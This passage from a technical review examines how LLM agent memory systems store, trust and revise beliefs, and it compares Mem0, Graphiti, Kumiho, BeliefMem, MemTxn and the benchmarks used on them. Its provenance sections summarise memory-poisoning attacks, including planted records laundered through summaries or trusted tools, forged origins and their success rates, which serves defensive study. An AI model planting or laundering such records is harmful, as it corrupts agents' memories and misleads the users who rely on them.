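In the last row, volume neither overturns the conclusion nor adds confidence to it, and this result doesn't depend on a cap below a neutral point. A true correction now counts slightly in its own favour, which isn't enough to overturn four trusted records but could settle a question on which the other evidence is balanced.

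This treatment assumes that a guessing channel repeats a single guess. If it guessed afresh each time, fifty agreeing records would be overwhelming evidence that it knew the answer. Assuming repetition is safer for a channel that anyone can write to, but it means that two people who investigate independently and publish on separate websites also count as one witness. Because one party could pose as many, the agent can count them separately only if it has reason to think they are independent beyond what is written on the pages.

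### Following an origin through summaries and tools

A channel cap fails if a record can acquire a better label on its way into memory. In Singh's experiments, the false value won every time when planted records passed through a trusted tool and received its high cap, but never when the records kept the cap of their original channel. Singh simulated this origin tracking but didn't build it, and assigned the channel caps by hand.

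In outline, tracking works as follows:

1. When information enters, an ordinary program records its channel. The language model can't edit this record.
2. When a tool returns a result, the program attaches the tool's own label and the labels of the data that the tool read.
3. When the model writes a note, the program attaches the labels of everything the model had in view.
4. When the agent later uses the note, the program applies the lowest cap among those labels.

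If O(N) now stands for all the origins attached to note N, then

cap(N) = min of cap(i) over all i in O(N)

These origins differ from the reasons an agent records so that it can withdraw a conclusion later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from information that influenced it. A false record can influence a summary without supporting anything in it, and the model that wrote the summary may not list that record as a reason. Links the model declares, like those in Tether, can therefore show which conclusions to withdraw but can't show that a note is free of outside influence.

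Labelling each note with every source in view can give some notes a cap that is too low. If an agent reads a web page and the user then says the project uses Postgres, the agent's note about Postgres receives the web's low cap. After a few rounds of summarising, most of the memory could carry the lowest cap. The program can limit this by copying the user's exact words into a separate note before the model rewrites anything. That note has only one origin, so it keeps the user's cap.

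*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compared defences on eight models against planted records that reached memory through summaries, tools or apparent agreement between sources. Scoring records by their content let 68% of these attacks succeed. Tracking which records a note descended from let 47% succeed, because summaries and tools broke the trail. When a system permanently tied each record's authority to its origin, no attacks succeeded in 192 trials for each route, and the system allowed every legitimate action in the test.

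The label also has to be kept when the agent first rewrites the memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering by source fails once a summary drops the source but still sounds authoritative. Keeping the source visible in the text was not enough, because models still acted on the content, as the experiments with untrusted markers would suggest. A program had to check the recorded authority before each risky action. Without trustworthy source records, that check blocked actions the user had confirmed.

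In *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks using planted records succeeded about 80% of the time when an agent ranked its memories only by how useful they seemed. They never succeeded when the ranking also penalised doubtful origins, but forging a record's origin weakened this protection. Wang and colleagues report that few of the systems they surveyed protect records against tampering or can prove where the records came from. Until systems can do this, an agent should trust a source label no more than it trusts the least reliable person or program able to write one.

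### What protection costs when nobody attacks

In most sessions nobody plants anything, so a defence must also work without disrupting ordinary use. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on harmless conversations. None detectably reduced accuracy, although the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. The provenance check used no extra tokens, and all four defences together used 4.5% more.

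One of the four had a model screen memories as the agent retrieved them. The model withheld at least one memory on 15% of the questions. A blind review of a sample of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two. The provenance check never intervened, so it caused no such losses, but the test also couldn't show how much is lost when a check blocks something true, which Singh's 54% does measure.

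*Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues that researchers should report how useful a memory remains, since an agent that rejects everything also resists every attack. The study planted false statements in an established memory test and ranked memories partly by how trustworthy their channel was. In one setting this was no better than no defence (p = 0.80). In another it worked, even though most of the untrusted content was harmless. Lowering a record's rank protects only weakly, because a planted record still reaches the model if too few higher-ranked records match the question.

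Recording where a memory came from can also help when nobody is attacking. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each item with its origin and its role, such as a claim or the evidence for it. The system answered questions about long conversations better than existing systems, but used more computation when writing to memory.

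An agent can learn from some true corrections that arrive through weak channels without trusting those channels more. If a web page states that the project no longer uses Postgres, the agent can leave its belief unchanged and check the project's configuration file. The page determines only what the agent checks, and the new belief rests on the file. This works for facts the agent can inspect. For the user's wishes, or past events that left no other record, the agent has to ask someone or remain unsure.

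## How current memory systems decide what to keep and believe

Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday that a project uses MySQL, and on Friday that it uses Postgres. A memory system can replace Monday's note, keep both notes, or record that Monday's claim stopped being true on Friday. Each choice roughly matches an operation from the theory. Replacing the note is revision that always gives priority to the newest report. Keeping both postpones revision until a model reads them. Putting an end date on the old note is update, because it treats the world as having changed.

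None of these is right in every case. If the user moved the project to another database, update is correct. If the user misspoke on Monday, an end date leaves a false record that the project used MySQL until Friday. If Friday's claim came from an old wiki page, the agent should probably keep believing what the user told it on Monday.

### From overwriting to appending

Until April 2026, Mem0's memory software for agents used one language model call to extract facts from each exchange and a second to compare them with the stored notes and choose whether to add, update or delete. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds notes. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in memory, so the agent can still work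 out what "your old neighborhood" refers to.

Mem0 relies on its search ranking to choose between the old fact and the new one. The ranking uses dates internally, but the search doesn't return them as separate fields. Sample code that Mem0 published in September 2026 retrieves three notes and gives the model only their text, as a bulleted list. If the list contains "Project uses MySQL" and "Project uses Postgres", the model has no source or date to help it choose, unless the text includes one. Prioritized merging would need the reliability of each report, which this list doesn't include.

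Mem0 now also stores the agent's own statements, with the same weight as the user's. With this change, accuracy on LongMemEval (a test described below) rose from 46.4% to 98.2% for questions about what the assistant had said. A first-hand report of an action, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", belongs in memory. But giving equal weight to a conclusion, such as "The cache probably caused the outage", removes the distinction between reports and conclusions, which a later reader needs.

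The sample program also creates the kind of loop where Chen and colleagues saw errors spread. After each reply, it passes the whole exchange back to memory, including the system message that lists the retrieved notes. Mem0 removes duplicates before storing anything, but a reply that restates an old note in new words could still become a new record. Mem0 also ranks recently accessed notes higher and lets unused ones fade, so reading a note makes the agent more likely to read it again, whether or not it is true.

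A-MEM's links between related notes can help an agent find a conflicting note, but they don't settle which note to believe.

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes how Letta has been able, since February 2026, to keep memories as text files in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A later edit replaces the earlier text, which stays in the history. If two agents change the same lines at once, Git reports a conflict, and a person or a model has to resolve it. Git compares only wording, so it would not detect a contradiction between "MySQL" in one file and "Postgres" in another. The history shows which agent made an edit, but not who gave the agent the information, unless the agent wrote that down.

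### Dated facts and separate opinions

When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti, the software behind the memory product Zep, marks the old fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it (Zhu and Wu, 2026, *Agent Zero Memory*). Graphiti records when each fact was true and when the system learned it, and links the fact to the conversation it came from.

With both dates, Graphiti can in principle distinguish a correction from a change in the world, but a language model has to infer from the conversation which one happened. If the model infers the wrong one, the graph contains a false history with precise dates.

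Hindsight goes furthest in separating what an agent heard from what it concluded. It has four stores, for facts, experiences, observations and opinions. Facts link back to their sources, and each opinion has a confidence that changes with new evidence. According to Zhu and Wu, however, newer information replaces older information when Hindsight merges beliefs, and the system keeps no record of what the agent believed before. The agent therefore can't check whether it had good reason to drop an earlier opinion.

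Park makes a competing system, as do Zhu and Wu, so their descriptions of rival systems should be read with some caution. For example, Zhu and Wu compare their results with the score Mem0 published in April 2026, but they describe Mem0 as using the overwriting design it abandoned that month.

### Checking a note against its source

MemTxn, which is unrelated to the similarly named MemTX, checks each note before accepting it. A proposed note has a value v and a quoted passage e from a source text D. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, require

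accept = complete ∧ (e occurs in D) ∧ (T(v) ≼ T(e))

Here "complete" means that no required field is missing, T(x) is the sequence of content words in x, and ≼ means that all the words on the left appear on the right in the same order. In a test with 60 supported notes and 179 corrupted ones, the rule made no mistakes. A simpler check, which required only that most of the words match, accepted all 179 corrupted notes.

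The corrupted notes had an added negation, a word from outside the source, or words in a different order. The rule should catch all of these, but it can't catch omissions. If the source reads "Postgres is not supported" and the note reads "Postgres is supported", the note passes because all its words appear in the source in the same order. A note that leaves out a "probably" also passes.

MemTxn uses a form of credibility-limited revision in which a claim counts as credible if some passage contains its words, no matter who wrote the passage. Cui and colleagues state that they don't guarantee the source is true. When two accepted notes conflict, MemTxn shows the model only the newer one. It can also restore the full set of current notes after a database fault, which it did in all 272 runs of the hardest test. This repairs damaged storage but doesn't withdraw conclusions that have lost their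 support.

Agent Zero Memory applies its check to answers instead. It labels every item with its origin (a scan, an inference, a document, a conversation or manual entry), the time, and a pointer to the evidence. It keeps the user's curated notes separate from the system's inferences. When the agent answers a question, it may cite only items it opened while searching, and it must decline to answer if those items don't support every claim.

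Zhu and Wu overstate the strength of this "citation lock" when they argue that it makes fabrication structurally impossible. A program can check that the agent opened each cited item, but the model has to judge whether the item supports the claim. If an opened note is false, the agent can also give a false answer with correct citations. Zhu and Wu leave to future work how the agent should choose between conflicting versions, including when it should ask the user. The origin labels would be a good starting point for trust caps like those in Nous.

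### Kumiho and the AGM postulates

Park's system, Kumiho, is the most ambitious attempt to connect an agent's memory to the formal theory of belief revision. Park's company sells Kumiho as a cloud service, so Park's account of it describes the company's own product.

Kumiho stores each topic as an item with a series of versions that never change. Tags such as "current" point to particular versions. The agent's belief base is everything in the tagged versions:

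B = φ(τ(t₁)) ∪ φ(τ(t₂)) ∪ …

where τ(t) is the version that tag t points to, and φ gives its contents. To revise by a statement A, the system:

1. creates a new version that contains A;
2. links it to the old version with the label "supersedes";
3. moves the "current" tag to the new version.

The system gives up a belief A by removing the tags from every version that contains A, or by hiding the whole item from searches. It keeps the old versions, so a person can look up what the agent believed on any date, or undo a mistake by moving a tag back.

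Park claims that these operations satisfy success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality (postulates K\*2 to K\*6 in the standard numbering). Success holds because the new version contains A and the tag points to it. This is also the main weakness for an agent whose sources differ in reliability. The operations take only A and the item to change as inputs, not who reported A, so a claim from a web page can move the tag as easily as one from the user. The agent therefore accepts whatever someone writes, unless it has screened out doubtful claims beforehand.

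Extensionality is of limited use here because Park treats stored statements as logically independent, so two simple statements are equivalent only if they are identical. "Prefers cool tones" filed under "colour" and the same words filed under "palette" count as different beliefs. Park acknowledges that the guarantees apply only after a model has turned ordinary language into records.

The arguments for vacuity and consistency conflict. To show that the agent's beliefs stay consistent, Park assumes that no two different stored statements can contradict each other. Under that assumption, "database: MySQL" and "database: Postgres" are compatible, so vacuity requires the agent to keep both. But Kumiho moves the tag and drops MySQL. Elsewhere, Park treats "blue" and "black" as contradictory values for a user's favourite colour. That removes the problem with vacuity but no longer guarantees consistency,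 because a second item about the database might still contain MySQL. The logic needs a rule that each topic has at most one value, but Park lists such rules among the things the logic can't express.

### Relevance, Core-Retainment and Recovery

Park also claims two postulates that Hansson proposed for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment. They are meant to prevent an agent from giving up beliefs unnecessarily. As Park states them, the two are identical (Hansson's Relevance is stricter). If giving up A removes another statement C, there must be a set S of stored statements such that

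S does not imply A, but S ∪ {C} does.

Suppose one version contains both "the project uses Postgres" and "the staging server is up". When the agent gives up the first statement, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, so the second disappears too. No suitable S exists, because adding a statement about the server never helps imply one about the database. Park concedes this but counts the removal as relevant because the two statements shared a version. Sharing a version is a fact about storage, not logic, so the postulates fail in this case.

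Relevance and Core-Retainment do hold if every version contains a single statement, which Kumiho allows. But then Recovery, which Park rejects, holds too. If the agent gives up "the project uses Postgres" and adds it again, it has exactly the same statements as before. Recovery fails only when versions contain several statements, and then Relevance and Core-Retainment fail as well. Park's claim that those two hold while Recovery fails is therefore false in both cases.

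The reason for violating Recovery also matters. In the Cleopatra example, the reader shouldn't get the old beliefs back, because they came from a novel. Here, the agent loses a good report about the server only because it was stored in the same record as something else.

Park leaves the two supplementary postulates, K\*7 and K\*8, open. Proving them would require an ordering of beliefs by how readily the agent should give them up. Park considers ordering them by date, by how many other beliefs depend on them, or by a confidence score, and suggests different orderings for preferences, facts and inferences. For facts, Park proposes counting supporting sources, but copies of one source would then count as extra support unless the system also checked that the sources were independent. Park also compares the chain of versions to Darwiche and Pearl's framework, but proves none of its postulates,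 C1 to C4.

Kumiho also links conclusions to what they depend on. If a client who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, the system can find an earlier decision to use an earth-tone palette. Unlike Tether and MemTX, it leaves that decision in force until the agent reconsiders it.

### What 49 passed tests can show

The software passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios. In each scenario, a program creates beliefs in an empty graph, revises or removes some, and checks whether the result meets a postulate. The harder cases include ten quick revisions of one item, items named "color" and "colour", and a chain of four dependent beliefs.

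These tests can catch programming errors, such as a tag that fails to move, but they can't prove a postulate, which is a claim about every possible case. The suite passed on Relevance and Core-Retainment even though both fail when a version contains two unrelated statements, so it must have either omitted that case or checked a weaker condition. The tests also skip turning conversation into records and finding those records again, the steps where an agent is most likely to go wrong. As Park notes, they don't measure whether the memory system improves an agent's behavior.

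The search step matters because it can return versions that have been replaced. In one example from real use, a user's favourite colour was blue on February 5, and the user changed it to black on February 7. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions, with blue scoring 4.70 and black 3.27. Park assumes in arguing for consistency that the agent never retrieves untagged versions, but here the agent saw both and relied on an instruction in its prompt to prefer the newer one.

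### Several conclusions with probabilities

BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory* (May 2026), stores several candidate conclusions about each question, each with its own probability. A language model estimates how strongly a new observation supports a conclusion, as a number Δ between 0 and 1. If the conclusion already has probability p, the new value is

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

The noisy-OR rule treats each piece of evidence as an independent chance of establishing the conclusion, so the conclusion remains unestablished only if every piece fails. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9.

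The update does not check whether two observations share an origin. If the agent merges the same piece of evidence twice, with strength 0.7 each time, the probability becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The table compares this with the same mistake under Bayes' rule, starting from even odds with a source that is right 70% of the time.

| Times the agent counts the evidence | Noisy-OR | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
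| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.99 (the cap) | 0.97 |

The correct value is 0.70 in every row. Noisy-OR inflates it faster, and it would give 0.91 for two reports whether or not they were independent. It also raises confidence on weak support that should have no effect. Under Bayes' rule, a source that is right half the time doesn't change the probability of a yes-or-no claim, but under noisy-OR, evidence with Δ = 0.5 raises it from 0.7 to 0.85.

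BeliefMem could prevent the simplest double counting with data it already has. For conversations, it stores the identifiers of the messages behind each conclusion, so it could skip merging evidence from a message already listed. Detecting a copied web page would require more information.

In BeliefMem, contradiction has a much stronger effect than agreement. When an observation supports a different conclusion about the same question, the old conclusion's probability drops to 0.25, however much evidence it had. Suppose twenty reports have raised "Postgres" to 0.99, and one web page then supports "MySQL". Postgres falls to 0.25 and MySQL enters at 0.7 or more. If the user then repeats that the database is Postgres, with strength 0.7, Postgres rises to 0.775 and MySQL falls to 0.25. With two candidates, the most recently supported one always has the higher probability. BeliefMem is therefore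 closer to revision by recency than its use of probabilities suggests, although the model can still see the losing candidate.

The system did well in its developers' tests. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it scored 42.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 41.0 for the older version of Mem0. In a text-based game about household chores, it completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best alternative.

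| Version of BeliefMem | Household tasks | LoCoMo word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates, probabilities hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely candidate | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On household tasks, most of the gain came from showing the alternatives, not from their probabilities. But the last row may exaggerate the benefit, because the reduced version of BeliefMem was a weak example of storing single conclusions. Mem0 also stored single conclusions, and it succeeded in 39.8% of household tasks.

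In another test, the developers found 102 strongly flawed conclusions in BeliefMem's memory and supplied a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept one conclusion per question. None of these experiments varied how reliable the sources were.

### The systems compared

| System | What it writes | When notes conflict | Record of origin | What the model reads | Closest operation |
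| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0, before April 2026 | Extracted facts | Updates or deletes the old note | Lost on update | Best matches | Revision, newest first |
| Mem0, now | Extracted facts, including the agent's statements | Keeps both | The user's account | Text of the best matches, in the sample code | Revision left to the reader |
| Graphiti | Relations with dates | Ends the old relation | Link to the conversation | Matches from text and graph search | Update |
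| A-MEM | Linked notes | Keeps linked notes | Links to related notes | Related notes | Revision left to the reader |
| Letta | Text files | Newer edit wins; simultaneous edits need a decision | History of edits | Files or passages the agent loads | Revision, newest first |
| Hindsight | Facts, experiences, observations and opinions | Newer information wins | Source of each fact | Combined results of four searches | Revision, newest first |
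| Agent Zero Memory | Events, a graph and curated notes | Keeps both | Origin, time and evidence | A cited answer with a confidence score | Revision left to the reader |
| MemTxn | Values worded as in the source | Shows only the newer note | Quoted passage | The newer note | Credibility-limited revision, newest first |
| Kumiho | Versions of items | Moves a tag to the newer version | Links to evidence | Both versions, in the example from real use | Revision, newest first |
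| BeliefMem | Candidate conclusions | Lowers the old candidate to 0.25 | Supporting messages | Up to four candidates with probabilities | Revision, newest first |

Several of these systems record where a note came from, but none is described as using the source's reliability to decide which of two conflicting claims to accept. Hindsight and Agent Zero Memory most clearly separate reports from the agent's own conclusions. MemTxn does so indirectly, by rejecting most conclusions that go beyond the wording of a source.

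### What the benchmarks reward

Developers mostly compare these systems on a few shared tests. LoCoMo, one of these, has ten long conversations and 1,540 standard questions. The standard questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, dates, and general knowledge combined with the conversation. Another 446 questions are about things that never came up, and the system should decline to answer them. Park observes that the test doesn't require a system to detect contradictions, replace beliefs or trace their consequences.

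LongMemEval has 500 questions, some of which ask for the current value of a fact that changed. Agent Zero Memory answered 95.6% correctly. A slightly weaker version scored 95.2% with its full search and 93.6% when Zhu and Wu restricted it to plain text matching. Most of the test therefore seems to measure whether a system can find and read the right passage.

MemoryAgentBench has a section on conflicting facts, FactConsolidation, which always counts the latest statement as correct. In one case, the notes first list the film director Cédric Klapisch as a citizen of France and later as a citizen of Malaysia, and the expected answer is Malaysia. Cui and colleagues tested several systems on 800 of these questions. With GPT-5.4 as the answering model, MemTxn scored 49.3 on word overlap, A-MEM 42.4, Mem0 33.1 and Zep 31.3. Ordinary search with no special treatment of conflicts scored 32.3.

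MemTxn leads because it applies the rule that defines a correct answer, which is to choose the newest fact. An agent that trusted a good encyclopedia over an unexplained later claim would answer "France" and get no credit. The rule was not enough for questions that depended on several facts, on which MemTxn scored only 14.7.

Mem0's results on BEAM, a test with histories of up to ten million tokens, suggest that following a change is easier than handling a contradiction. At one million tokens, Mem0 scored 65.0% on knowledge updates and 35.7% on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in any category. At ten million tokens, the scores were 75.0% and 32.5%.

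Developers' own scores can also be hard to reproduce. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether an agent remembers an earlier constraint that the question only hints at, Park reports 93.3% for Kumiho. When the test's creators ran the system, it scored in the mid-80s, still far above the 45.7% of the best published alternative. The test does not measure how well a system chooses between sources.

LoCoMo, LongMemEval and FactConsolidation don't vary how reliable the sources are, so a system can do very well on them without being able to weigh one source against another. FactConsolidation could test this ability if its statements came from sources of differing reliability. If the newer statement came from the less reliable source in half of the cases, and the more reliable source was always right, a system that always chose the newest statement would get that half wrong.
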